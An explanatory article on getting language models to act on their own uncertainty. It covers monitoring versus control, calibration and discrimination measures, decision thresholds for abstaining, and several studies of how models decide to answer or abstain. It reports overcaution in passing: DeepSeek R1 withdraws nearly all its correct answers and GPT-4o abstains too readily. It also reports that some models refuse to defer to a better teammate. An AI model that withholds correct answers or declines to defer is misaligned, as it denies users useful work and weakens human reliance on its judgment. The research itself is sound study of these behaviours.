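# Training language models to act on their own uncertainty

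## Monitoring, control and the rule that connects them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It usually answers a factual question whether or not its training covered the fact, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. However, the probabilities it gives to its own words, and the activations inside the network, often predict to some degree whether an answer is correct. Researchers who train models to act on their own uncertainty try to make behaviour depend on that information. They want a model to answer when it is probably right, and otherwise to say "I don't know", look the matter up or pass the question to a person.

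To act on its own uncertainty, a model must do two separate things. It must assess its own knowledge, or its chance of being right, which psychologists call monitoring. It must also use that assessment to change what it does, which they call control. A monitoring-control gap exists when a model has information about its own reliability but its decisions do not reflect it. Such a model needs a different fix from one that lacks that information, although the two can behave identically.

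Psychologists group monitoring and control under metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people. It lists metacognition as one of ten cognitive faculties and as one of the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps.

### Two levels, and two directions of information

The standard account of monitoring and control comes from research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into an object level, which carries out a task such as searching memory for the capital of Finland, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of how the task is going. Monitoring passes information from the object level up to the meta-level, and control passes decisions back down, which can start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset,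 where monitoring is listening and control is speaking.

Control is like speaking into a telephone handset, which gives the speaker no information about the other end, while monitoring is like listening, which doesn't change anything there. Nelson and Narens therefore treat the two as logically independent, though they usually occur together in people. They describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it.

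Studies of people suggest that willingness to answer can change while memory does not. In the studies that Nelson and Narens review, people who had taken marijuana gave more wrong answers in recall tests, and climbers at high altitude on Mount Everest gave fewer. The probability of correct recall did not change in either case. Similarly, training a model to say "I don't know" more often may shift only its threshold for answering, without changing how well it distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

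Nelson and Narens regard people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds, so they treat a report of confidence as data to explain, not as a direct reading. For example, someone who thinks of two plausible answers but is allowed to give only one may report low confidence in it, even though each came to mind with high internal confidence. A language model's stated confidence, the number it writes when a user asks how sure it is, deserves similar caution because it may not match the internal confidence signal in the model's activations and output probabilities.

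*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) applies the framework to language models. The object level is the model's attempts at a problem, and the meta-level is its self-assessments and a learned control rule. The paper presents this as a practical translation, not a literal model of human memory, but it keeps the principle that monitoring is useful only when something connects it to control.

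Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, sets out the cases that follow from the independence of the two flows:

- **Monitoring without control.** Information about accuracy reaches the meta-level and behaviour does not change.
- **Control without monitoring.** The system applies a blanket policy, for instance declining a fixed share of questions regardless of which answers are likely to be wrong.
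- **Coupled monitoring and control.** The system holds back the answers that are likely to be wrong and gives the others.

To look for these patterns, Cacioli gave 20 models 524 forced-choice items and asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The main measure is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Eight had an average difference of at least 15 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39. DeepSeek R1 fits none of the patterns neatly. It withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers across the five main tasks, although nearly all its answers were right on four of them.

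The keep-everything pattern is consistent with monitoring without control, as Cacioli says, but a model with no monitoring would also show a difference of zero. To establish a gap between monitoring and control, a researcher has to measure monitoring separately and then show that the model's decisions don't depend on it. Each model also went through the battery only once, so its assignment to a pattern is provisional.

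### People choosing which answers to volunteer

An older experiment on people does take the separate measurements. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a 60-question general-knowledge test. Some wrote their own answers (the recall version) and others chose from five options. In the first phase the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. In the second phase they took the same test again but could skip any question. They earned one shekel for each right answer and lost one shekel for each wrong answer in the mild condition, or ten in the severe condition.

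The forced phase shows which answers a person can give and how confident they are in each, and the free phase shows how they act on that confidence. Koriat and Goldsmith modelled the decision as a cut-off, where a person volunteers an answer if its assessed probability of being correct reaches some criterion and withholds it otherwise. One cut-off per person reproduced 92% of the decisions. Volunteered answers had a mean confidence of 0.89, and withheld answers had a mean of 0.29.

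The students were much more accurate when they could skip questions. In the recall version, the share of right answers among those given was 47% when students had to answer everything, 76% with the mild penalty and 88% with the severe one. But they answered fewer questions correctly overall, volunteering a correct answer to only about 38%. Withholding always carries this risk, because it can remove doubtful answers but not improve them.

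People's average cut-off also rose with the penalty, from 0.61 when it was mild to 0.84 when it was severe. The cut-offs that maximise expected winnings are 0.50 and 0.91, so people adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. By contrast, language models often leave their decisions unchanged when a prompt states a penalty.

In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith impaired students' monitoring and kept everything else the same. They gave 30 students both ordinary questions and "deceptive" ones, which tend to bring a wrong answer confidently to mind. For example, many people asked for the capital of Australia think of Sydney. On the deceptive questions, mean confidence was 32% and accuracy was 12%. The students still used their confidence to decide which answers to volunteer, with much the same cut-off as on ordinary questions, but it hardly helped them. Of the answers they volunteered,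 21% were correct, and they needed 50% to break even.

Difficulty alone does not explain the failure. Koriat and Goldsmith put together another set of non-deceptive questions that was equally hard: students got 11% right when they had to answer every question. Letting them skip questions raised their accuracy to 63%. The students knew about as little in both cases, but on the non-deceptive questions they could tell which of their answers to trust.

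These students had no monitoring-control gap, because they acted on their confidence as usual, even though it was misleading. A language model that confidently gives a popular misconception may be in the same position, in which case training it to follow its confidence more closely would not help. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore distinguish how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, how closely decisions follow confidence, and how much confidence the person requires before answering. A model that abstains badly may have a fault in any of these.

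### What makes a confidence signal good

Confidence can be good in two senses that people often run together. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the rate of correct answers: of the answers a calibrated model gives at 70%, 70% are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. (Psychologists usually call it resolution.)

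Koriat and Goldsmith use extreme cases to show that calibration and discrimination can each exist without the other. A person who assigns 50% to every answer and gets half of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Someone who assigns 41% to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one has perfect discrimination but poor calibration.

Three measures recur in the research on language models:

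- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in it.
- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it responds to calibration and discrimination together.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

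Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher values are better for AUROC. None of the three measures what the model did, so a researcher could compute them all for a model that never abstains.

A high score for output consistency means that a model's probability is concentrated on one answer, but that answer can be wrong. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model can score as high by consistently answering Sydney as by consistently answering Canberra.

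### When to answer

How confident should a model be before it answers? That depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0, the payoffs that *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses to test models. If the model's chance of being right is c, it gains 1 with probability c and loses λ with probability 1 − c. The expected score from answering is therefore

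$$c - \lambda(1 - c) = (1 + \lambda)c - \lambda.$$

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which means

$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.91 when λ = 10, which are the two ideal cut-offs in the Haifa experiment. An ordinary benchmark that counts only correct answers has λ = 0, so the threshold is zero and a model should never abstain if the goal is to maximise its score.

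Often the alternative to answering is worth something. A model that can run a search or ask an expert may expect to gain h points by doing so, after subtracting the cost of the help. It should then answer alone only when (1 + λ)c − λ is at least h, which raises the threshold to

$$c \geq \frac{\lambda + h}{1 + \lambda}.$$

If λ is 4, the threshold is 0.8 when no help is available. Help worth half a point raises it to 0.9. Help worth a full point, the same as a guaranteed correct answer, raises it to 1, so the model should hand over every question it is not certain of. In practice, the value of help, h, will differ between questions, because a search engine that can confirm a date may be useless for a proof. To delegate well, a model would need to estimate the helper's chances of being right as well as its own.

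Rewards on a different scale can set the same threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the threshold. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. Dividing both rewards by 1 − τ gives the earlier form, with λ = τ/(1 − τ).

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests models on a 75% threshold worded in several ways. One version deducts 3 points for a mistake and gives nothing for "I don't know". Another deducts nothing for a mistake and gives 0.75 points for "I don't know" (λ = 0, h = 0.75). Adding 3 to every payoff in the first version and dividing by 4 gives the second, so both pose the same decision. A model that abstains at different rates under the two versions is responding to the phrasing.

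The rule assumes that c is the true chance of being right, but a model has only an estimate. Poor calibration matters because the model compares this estimate with a fixed threshold, so a model that is 20 points too confident will answer questions it should decline to answer. This error is fairly easy to fix if confidence still ranks the answers correctly, because someone can correct the scale or move the threshold. Poor discrimination can't be fixed this way, because no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when both have the same confidence.

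### A hundred questions

Suppose a calibrated model has confidence c = 0.9 on 60 questions and c = 0.3 on another 40. The penalty for a mistake is λ = 4, so the threshold is 0.8. If the model answered every question, it would on average get 54 of the first group right and 6 wrong, and 12 of the second group right and 28 wrong. The expected score per answer is +0.5 in the first group and −2.5 in the second.

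| Policy | Right | Wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | −70 |
| Withhold 40 at random | 39.6 | 20.4 | −42 |
| Withhold the 40 uncertain ones | 54 | 6 | +30 |

Random and selective withholding both abstain on 40% of questions, so the 72-point difference between their scores comes entirely from which questions go unanswered. Random withholding uses no monitoring, but it still scores 28 points higher than answering everything, because answering the average question in this set loses points. Refusing every question would score zero, which is higher still. A rise in score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use its own confidence, since it may simply be answering fewer questions.

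The remaining answers are 66% accurate under random withholding, the same as with no withholding, and 90% accurate under selective withholding. The selective policy still over-refuses, since it withholds 12 answers that would have been right, but at these stakes that is worth accepting because it also avoids 28 mistakes.

Suppose the model starts out overconfident and reports 97% on the first group and 85% on the second. Both figures exceed 80%, so a model that followed its stated confidence would answer everything and score −70. Training then corrects the reports to 90% and 30%. Expected calibration error falls from about 0.26 to zero, while AUROC stays at about 0.82 because the order of the two groups has not changed. The corrected reports would help a user or program discard the doubtful answers. But if the model still answers everything, its decisions are no better and its score remains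 −70.

If help is available at h = 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.85. The high-confidence questions are still above it. Handing over the other 40 adds 10 points, for a total of +40.

### Three ways of changing the model

Most attempts to close the gap rely on a few training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, adjusting the model's weights (its internal numerical parameters) to make those outputs more probable. Somebody has to choose the desired outputs in advance, such as a confidence figure, or "I don't know" for questions the model previously got wrong.

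LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. This takes far less memory than training all the weights, and engineers can remove the adapter afterwards. Because LoRA determines only which weights change, engineers can use it with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of copying example answers. A scoring function gives each output a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The payoff rule can be that reward, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses its version for both training and evaluation. The paper points out that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. In the hundred-question example, a model that could not tell the two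 groups apart would earn its highest reward by refusing every question.

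## How models already use confidence when deciding whether to answer

Ordinary chat models decline some questions when a prompt gives them the option, even without fine-tuning to do so. If those refusals depend on the model's confidence, training can adjust the existing connection between confidence and refusal, but otherwise it has to create one.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested in four phases whether models use confidence when deciding whether to answer. They converted 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a hard factual benchmark, to multiple choice with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They instructed the models to reply with a single digit, so the results concern factual recall and not long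 chains of reasoning.

### Measuring confidence before abstention is possible

In Phase 1 the models had to answer every question, like the students in the forced phase of the Haifa experiment. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. The first was the probability that a model assigned to the digit it chose. These probabilities were far too high, so the researchers divided the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant that gave the lowest expected calibration error on a separate set of questions. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, which was extremely overconfident. The second measure was stated confidence. In a separate prompt, the researchers showed each model its own answer and had it pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

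These measurements come first, from Phase 1 prompts that did not mention abstaining. Once a prompt offers that option, the probabilities of the answers partly reflect the decision whether to abstain, so they predict it almost trivially.

The rescaled probability predicted accuracy better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.63 (Gemma) to 0.75 (GPT-4o), compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence.

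### Letting the model abstain

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer (in fact, every question had one) and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o abstained because it was unsure or because some questions looked hard. They compared Phase 1 confidence with three other possible explanations: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia passages matched the question, and the question's topic and wording. With all of them in one statistical model, confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as any other predictor. Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three language models.

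However, most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions remains unexplained. On a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement over guessing the average and 1 is perfect, confidence alone scored 0.106 and all the predictors together scored 0.139. Although GPT-4o's abstention followed its confidence, it did only slightly better than abstaining at random. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% when it had to answer everything to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. With the option to abstain, it answered 30.0% of all questions correctly, compared with about 27.6% if it had withheld the same share of answers at random. This comparison is rough because adding a fifth option also changed some of its answers.

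The researchers also worked out each model's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. It was about 77% for GPT-4o and 38.6% for Gemma. By the payoff rule, a 77% threshold suits a penalty for wrong answers about 3.3 times the reward for right ones, and a 38.6% threshold suits a penalty about 0.6 times the reward. The prompt stated no payoffs, so neither threshold is strictly a mistake. But 38.6% is strangely low for a model told to be safe, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

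Models shift gradually from answering to abstaining around these thresholds. A drop of about 20 points in GPT-4o's confidence multiplied its odds of abstaining by only 2.7, so it often answered when its confidence was below its 77% threshold and often abstained when it was above.

### Changing the signal

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else drives both. So in Phase 3 the researchers intervened on Gemma directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations while it processes a prompt.

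To build the vector, they picked 25 questions on which Gemma gave its chosen answer much more probability than the abstain option, and 25 on which the margin was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The vector is the average activation in the high-margin group minus the average in the low-margin group. Adding it should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

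On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. This is good evidence that activations along this direction affect abstention and don't merely correlate with it.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The researchers extracted the direction from prompts that offered abstention, and they defined the two groups by the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode a simple preference for abstaining. They chose this design because steering vectors usually work best in the context they come from. They also estimate that 67% of the steering effect came from moving probability from abstaining to the answers, and 26% from a change in the decision rule. But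 the probability of the abstain option is almost the same thing as the decision, so the first figure would be large under almost any explanation.

Steering also had a much larger effect on how often Gemma abstained than on which answers it withheld. As the share of questions it answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

### Giving the model a threshold

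In Phase 4, the prompt set a confidence threshold of T%, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. It told the model to estimate privately the chance that its answer was right and to give the answer if that chance was above T%. Otherwise, the model was to output a 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice.

The researchers then estimated T\*, the instructed threshold at which a model with Phase 1 confidence C (in percent) is equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving aside a term for question difficulty, the result has the form

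$$T^* = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times C.$$

A model that applied the instruction exactly to this measure of confidence would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so at 80% confidence it would answer under any threshold up to 80%. These are the estimates that Kumaran and colleagues report, next to each model's behaviour in Phase 2:

| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Implicit threshold in Phase 2 | Scale | Shift | T\* at 80% confidence |
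|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38.6% | 0.66 | +1.0 | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74.2% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 75.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67.1% |

Gemma's scale of 0.66 means it gives its own confidence too little weight relative to the instruction. When its confidence rises by 10 points, the instructed threshold above which it usually abstains rises by only 6.6 points. At 80% confidence, that threshold is 53.5%. GPT-4o gives its confidence too much weight, but its large negative shift makes it overcautious too. The researchers suggest that the models may implicitly treat errors and unnecessary abstentions as unequally bad, but do not establish whether training causes this.

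Measurement error could explain at least some of Gemma's low scale. The analysis uses Phase 1 probabilities, while the prompt asks for a private estimate that nobody observes. If the two differ, abstention will look less sensitive to confidence than it is, and the estimated scale will tend to be too low. The instructed threshold accounted for most of the fit for Gemma, which was 0.342 with the threshold alone and 0.368 with confidence added. For GPT-4o, adding confidence more than doubled the fit, from 0.105 to 0.241.

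Gemma's result also depends on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one under which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not unusual, but it does show Gemma at its most responsive. Stating the threshold also makes the test easier. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* instead states the penalty for a mistake, so the model has to work out the threshold itself.

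### Games that need no confidence report

A model prompted to consider its confidence may imitate a careful person. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that models' descriptions of their own states are poor evidence, because models can reproduce the vast amount of human writing about introspection in their training data. Animals can't describe their own states, so researchers let them opt out of difficult trials and check whether they opt out of the ones they would fail. Ackerman adapted this method into two games.

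In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt includes an invented earlier round with feedback on the teammate's answers, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. Nobody asks the model how confident it is, and it gains nothing by sounding confident or modest.

The payoff rule sets no penalty for a wrong answer beyond the missed point (λ = 0), and delegating is worth the teammate's chance of being right (h). The threshold (λ + h)/(1 + λ) is therefore h, so the best strategy is for a model to answer when it is more likely to be right than its teammate. If the teammate gets 70% of questions right and the model has no information about which ones, it should answer those on which its own chance of being right is above 70%.

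A model could do fairly well at this game without consulting its own confidence, by handing over questions that look difficult. Ackerman first recorded which questions each model got right in an ordinary test, then calculated how strongly those results correlated with the model's decisions to answer, controlling for cues to difficulty. The cues were the question's length, its share of non-alphabetic characters, its subject, and, depending on the benchmark, either the type of answer it called for or a human rating of its difficulty. For models that reveal their output probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. If a model delegates only because a question would be hard for most people, controlling for this guess should remove the correlation.

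The 17 models, which included GPT-5 in non-thinking mode and Claude Opus 4.1, were tested on four question sets covering scientific reasoning and factual recall in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Many showed a statistically significant effect, but the largest partial correlation was 0.3, or about 9% of the variation left after the controls. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, though newer models generally did better.

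A model's score on this measure falls if its confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and also if its decisions don't follow its confidence. Ackerman therefore also compared decisions with the entropy of the model's earlier output probabilities, which is low when output consistency is high. This comparison measures how well a model used whatever signal it had. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, and most of the models with available probabilities showed a significant effect on both multiple-choice sets. The best result was higher than on the first measure, which suggests that weak confidence signals account for some of the poor results there. But the controls cover only the cues that Ackerman thought to include, and a model might still be responding to others.

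Some models also had a poor threshold for delegating. Nearly all delegated more when the teammate was better, but some delegated far too little even when the teammate had answered everything correctly in the earlier round, which made delegating every question the sensible policy. Ackerman suspects that post-training, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, biases some models against deferring.

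The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message that its previous answer was wrong, which may or may not be true. It must choose a different answer without being shown the previous one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would normally say and avoid saying it. The game measures whether the answer changes, so again the model doesn't have to describe itself.

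Answers also change for trivial reasons, such as a new prompt. As a baseline, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the model learns that its response was "lost in transmission" and must choose again. If the model changes a share n of its answers in the neutral version and a share g in the game, its score is

$$\frac{g - n}{1 - n}.$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 40% in the game scores 0.25. One that always avoids its previous answer scores 1.

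Some recent models did modestly well when Ackerman tested whether they could anticipate their own answers. Certain models seemed to succeed without anticipating them, but none of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested could account for the results of OpenAI's GPT models. The models that did well were not simply the ones that did well at the Delegate Game, so judging whether an answer is right, which abstention mainly depends on, seems to be a different ability from anticipating the answer.

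### When confidence predicts the decision better than the truth

Stated confidence was the worse guide to accuracy in the four-phase experiment, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the analysis accounted for output probabilities. A follow-up by the same first author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), tested what stated confidence measures. A model first answered a question and reported its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In a separate prompt, the model then saw its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for whether the answer was right and another for whether the model later abstained.

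For Gemma 3 27B on SimpleQA, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. It was better at predicting whether the model later chose to answer. This was true of all four non-reasoning models on both benchmarks, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the decision than for correctness. For calibrated output probabilities, the two AUROCs were usually about equal. In four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median difference of 0.16.

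This difference alone does not indicate a fault. If a model abstained exactly when its confidence fell below a cut-off, confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, even if it were a poor guide to whether the model's answers were correct. For the Haifa students, confidence predicted decisions almost perfectly.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that output probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer, that is not reliably related to whether the answer is right.

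This conclusion goes somewhat further than the test allows. Suppose a model makes a random error when it assesses its answer, and that error affects both its report and its later decision. The remainder would then predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct, even without a special component for commitment. Either way, the important result for training is that the report and the decision share something that is uninformative about accuracy.

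Kumaran trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's activations just after it had answered and before it saw the prompt about abstaining. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.95, while the best probe for correctness reached 0.64. This suggests the decision was largely determined before the model saw that prompt, by something only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

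A steering experiment on the newer Gemma 4 31B also resolves much of the objection to the earlier experiment. Kumaran took the steering directions from activations recorded before any prompt mentioned abstention, and steering the model towards low confidence still made it abstain more. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction unrelated to output probabilities had this effect, and steering along the part specific to output probabilities also shifted abstention.

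Part of Gemma's problem is therefore monitoring, because its stated confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Control is at least partly working, since its decisions follow that confidence to some extent. Gemma 3 27B withheld 75.1% of its wrong answers and 62.2% of its right ones. About half of the answers it withheld were correct, and accuracy on the answers it kept was about 64%, up from 54% overall. Training Gemma to follow its stated confidence more closely would make its reports and decisions agree better, but it would still make much the same mistakes. The Haifa students had the same problem with deceptive questions.

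Better monitoring might help GPT-4o more than Gemma 3 27B. On the same SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, while its output probabilities had 0.74. The output probabilities therefore contain useful information that its stated confidence leaves out, and training might teach the model to include it. Gemma's output probabilities reached only 0.62 and the probe on its activations only 0.64, so the model may not have much more information about its correctness on these questions for training to bring out.

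### Following the signal and setting the threshold

A model may abstain poorly because its decisions don't follow its confidence, or because they do but the threshold is wrong. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below 38.6%, but the stakes call for a threshold of 80%. It will give many answers that it should withhold, but its decisions follow its confidence perfectly, so raising the threshold to 80% would fix the problem. If a model instead abstains equally often at every level of confidence, changing the threshold won't help, because its decisions don't depend on confidence.

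These cases can't be distinguished by the overall abstention rate, which also changes easily with the prompt. In Kumaran's experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 72% of SimpleQA questions when told to be cautious and on 35% when it wasn't. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 27% of questions when abstaining was a fifth option alongside four answers, and on 68% when it was shown its own answer and had to decide whether to stand by it, although both prompts contained nearly the same warning.

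To separate the two faults, a researcher needs to measure the model's confidence before it decides whether to answer, and to set payoffs that determine the correct threshold. The researcher can then check how steeply abstention rises as confidence falls, and at what confidence the model switches between answering and abstaining. Without both checks, fine-tuning that raises abstention from 27% to 68% of questions may have done no more than a change of prompt format could.

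## Why stated confidence often leaves the decision unchanged

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* introduces RiskEval, which tests whether a model's decisions depend on the penalty for a mistake by changing only that penalty. The prompt states the payoffs as 1 for a right answer, −λ for a mistake and 0 for abstaining, then asks for an answer and a confidence level. The penalty λ ranges from 0.1 to 100. Under these payoffs, a model should answer whenever it is more than 9% confident at the lowest penalty, but only when it is more than 99% confident at the highest.

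Ten models took the test, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. They answered questions from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (extremely hard questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so a rise in confidence does not explain why they kept answering. A second version of the prompt told them to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

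RiskEval uses three measures of the decisions:

- **Policy consistency** is the share of questions on which the model does what the payoff rule recommends, given the confidence it stated.
- **Normalised regret** is zero when the model follows the rule, and otherwise the distance between its stated confidence and the threshold. A model that answers at 70% confidence when the threshold is 91% has a regret of 0.21.
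- **Normalised utility** is the average score divided by 1 + λ, which makes different penalties comparable.

For a model that answers everything with accuracy a, the last measure simplifies to accuracy minus the threshold:

$$\frac{a - \lambda(1-a)}{1+\lambda} = a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

On the two harder benchmarks, policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5 and fell sharply from 10 upwards. The paper describes this as a shift into unstable behaviour, but a model that always answers would produce the same drop. The confidence threshold for answering rises from 83% at λ = 5 to 91% at λ = 10, and on Humanity's Last Exam five of the ten models had an average confidence between those figures. For many questions, the rule's recommendation therefore changes from answering to abstaining, even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

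### Do the models know they are probably wrong?

The paper concludes that models often "know" their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. On Humanity's Last Exam, it is doubtful that they "know" it. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a program had applied the payoff rule to its stated confidence.

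| Model | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Own score | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | 0.619 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
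| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Calibration error ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 across all ten models. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, but its calibration error implies that only about 7% of its answers were right. Its stated confidence is therefore little evidence that it detected when its answers were probably wrong.

Some models' more confident answers were still more likely to be correct. RiskEval measures this by discarding the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of those that remain. If confidence carries no information, this average is about the same as overall accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.53, compared with an overall accuracy of roughly 0.4, so its confidence carried some information. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 0.05.

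Applying the payoff rule raised all ten scores, which the paper interprets as confirmation that models often have useful confidence but don't act on it. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score for refusing every question, so at these penalties withholding every answer would have done better than relying on the models' confidence. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero mainly because its average confidence was only 51%, so the rule withheld most of its answers. The improvement is good evidence that the models answered too often, but much weaker evidence that their confidence was useful. Even when the average includes the low penalties, only Gemini 3 Flash scores above zero under the rule, at 0.005.

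The evidence for a monitoring-control gap is better on GPQA Diamond. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini had a calibration error of 0.09 but followed the rule on only 16% of questions. Its own decisions scored −0.181, while following the rule would have scored +0.007. Refusing everything would have scored 0, which is nearly all of that gain. But even a model that got every question right would score only 0.09 at λ = 10 and 0.01 at λ = 100, so the remaining 0.007 is not negligible. It therefore seems that GPT-5 mini's confidence could be used to identify some answers worth giving even at these penalties, but the model made little use of it when deciding whether to answer.

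However, a model does not always benefit from following its stated confidence. On GSM8K, GPT-5 nano reported 81% confidence on average, though about 97% of its answers were right. At high penalties it followed the rule on only 2% of questions, and imposing the rule would have lowered its score from 0.005 to 0.002. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash was so overconfident that the rule often required it to answer. This gave it the highest policy consistency of the ten models, but it still scored −0.775.

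RiskEval states the penalty but not the confidence threshold, so a model might also be willing to act on its confidence but fail to work out how confident it needs to be to answer.

### Keeping every answer, right or wrong

RiskEval compares a model's decisions with its stated confidence, which makes an overconfident model look more consistent than it should. Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery instead compares the decisions with whether the answers are correct. The model chooses whether to keep or withdraw each answer, then whether to bet that it is right. Five of the battery's six tasks cover learning rules about invented words, judging factual claims, social inference, attention and comparing quantities, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger.

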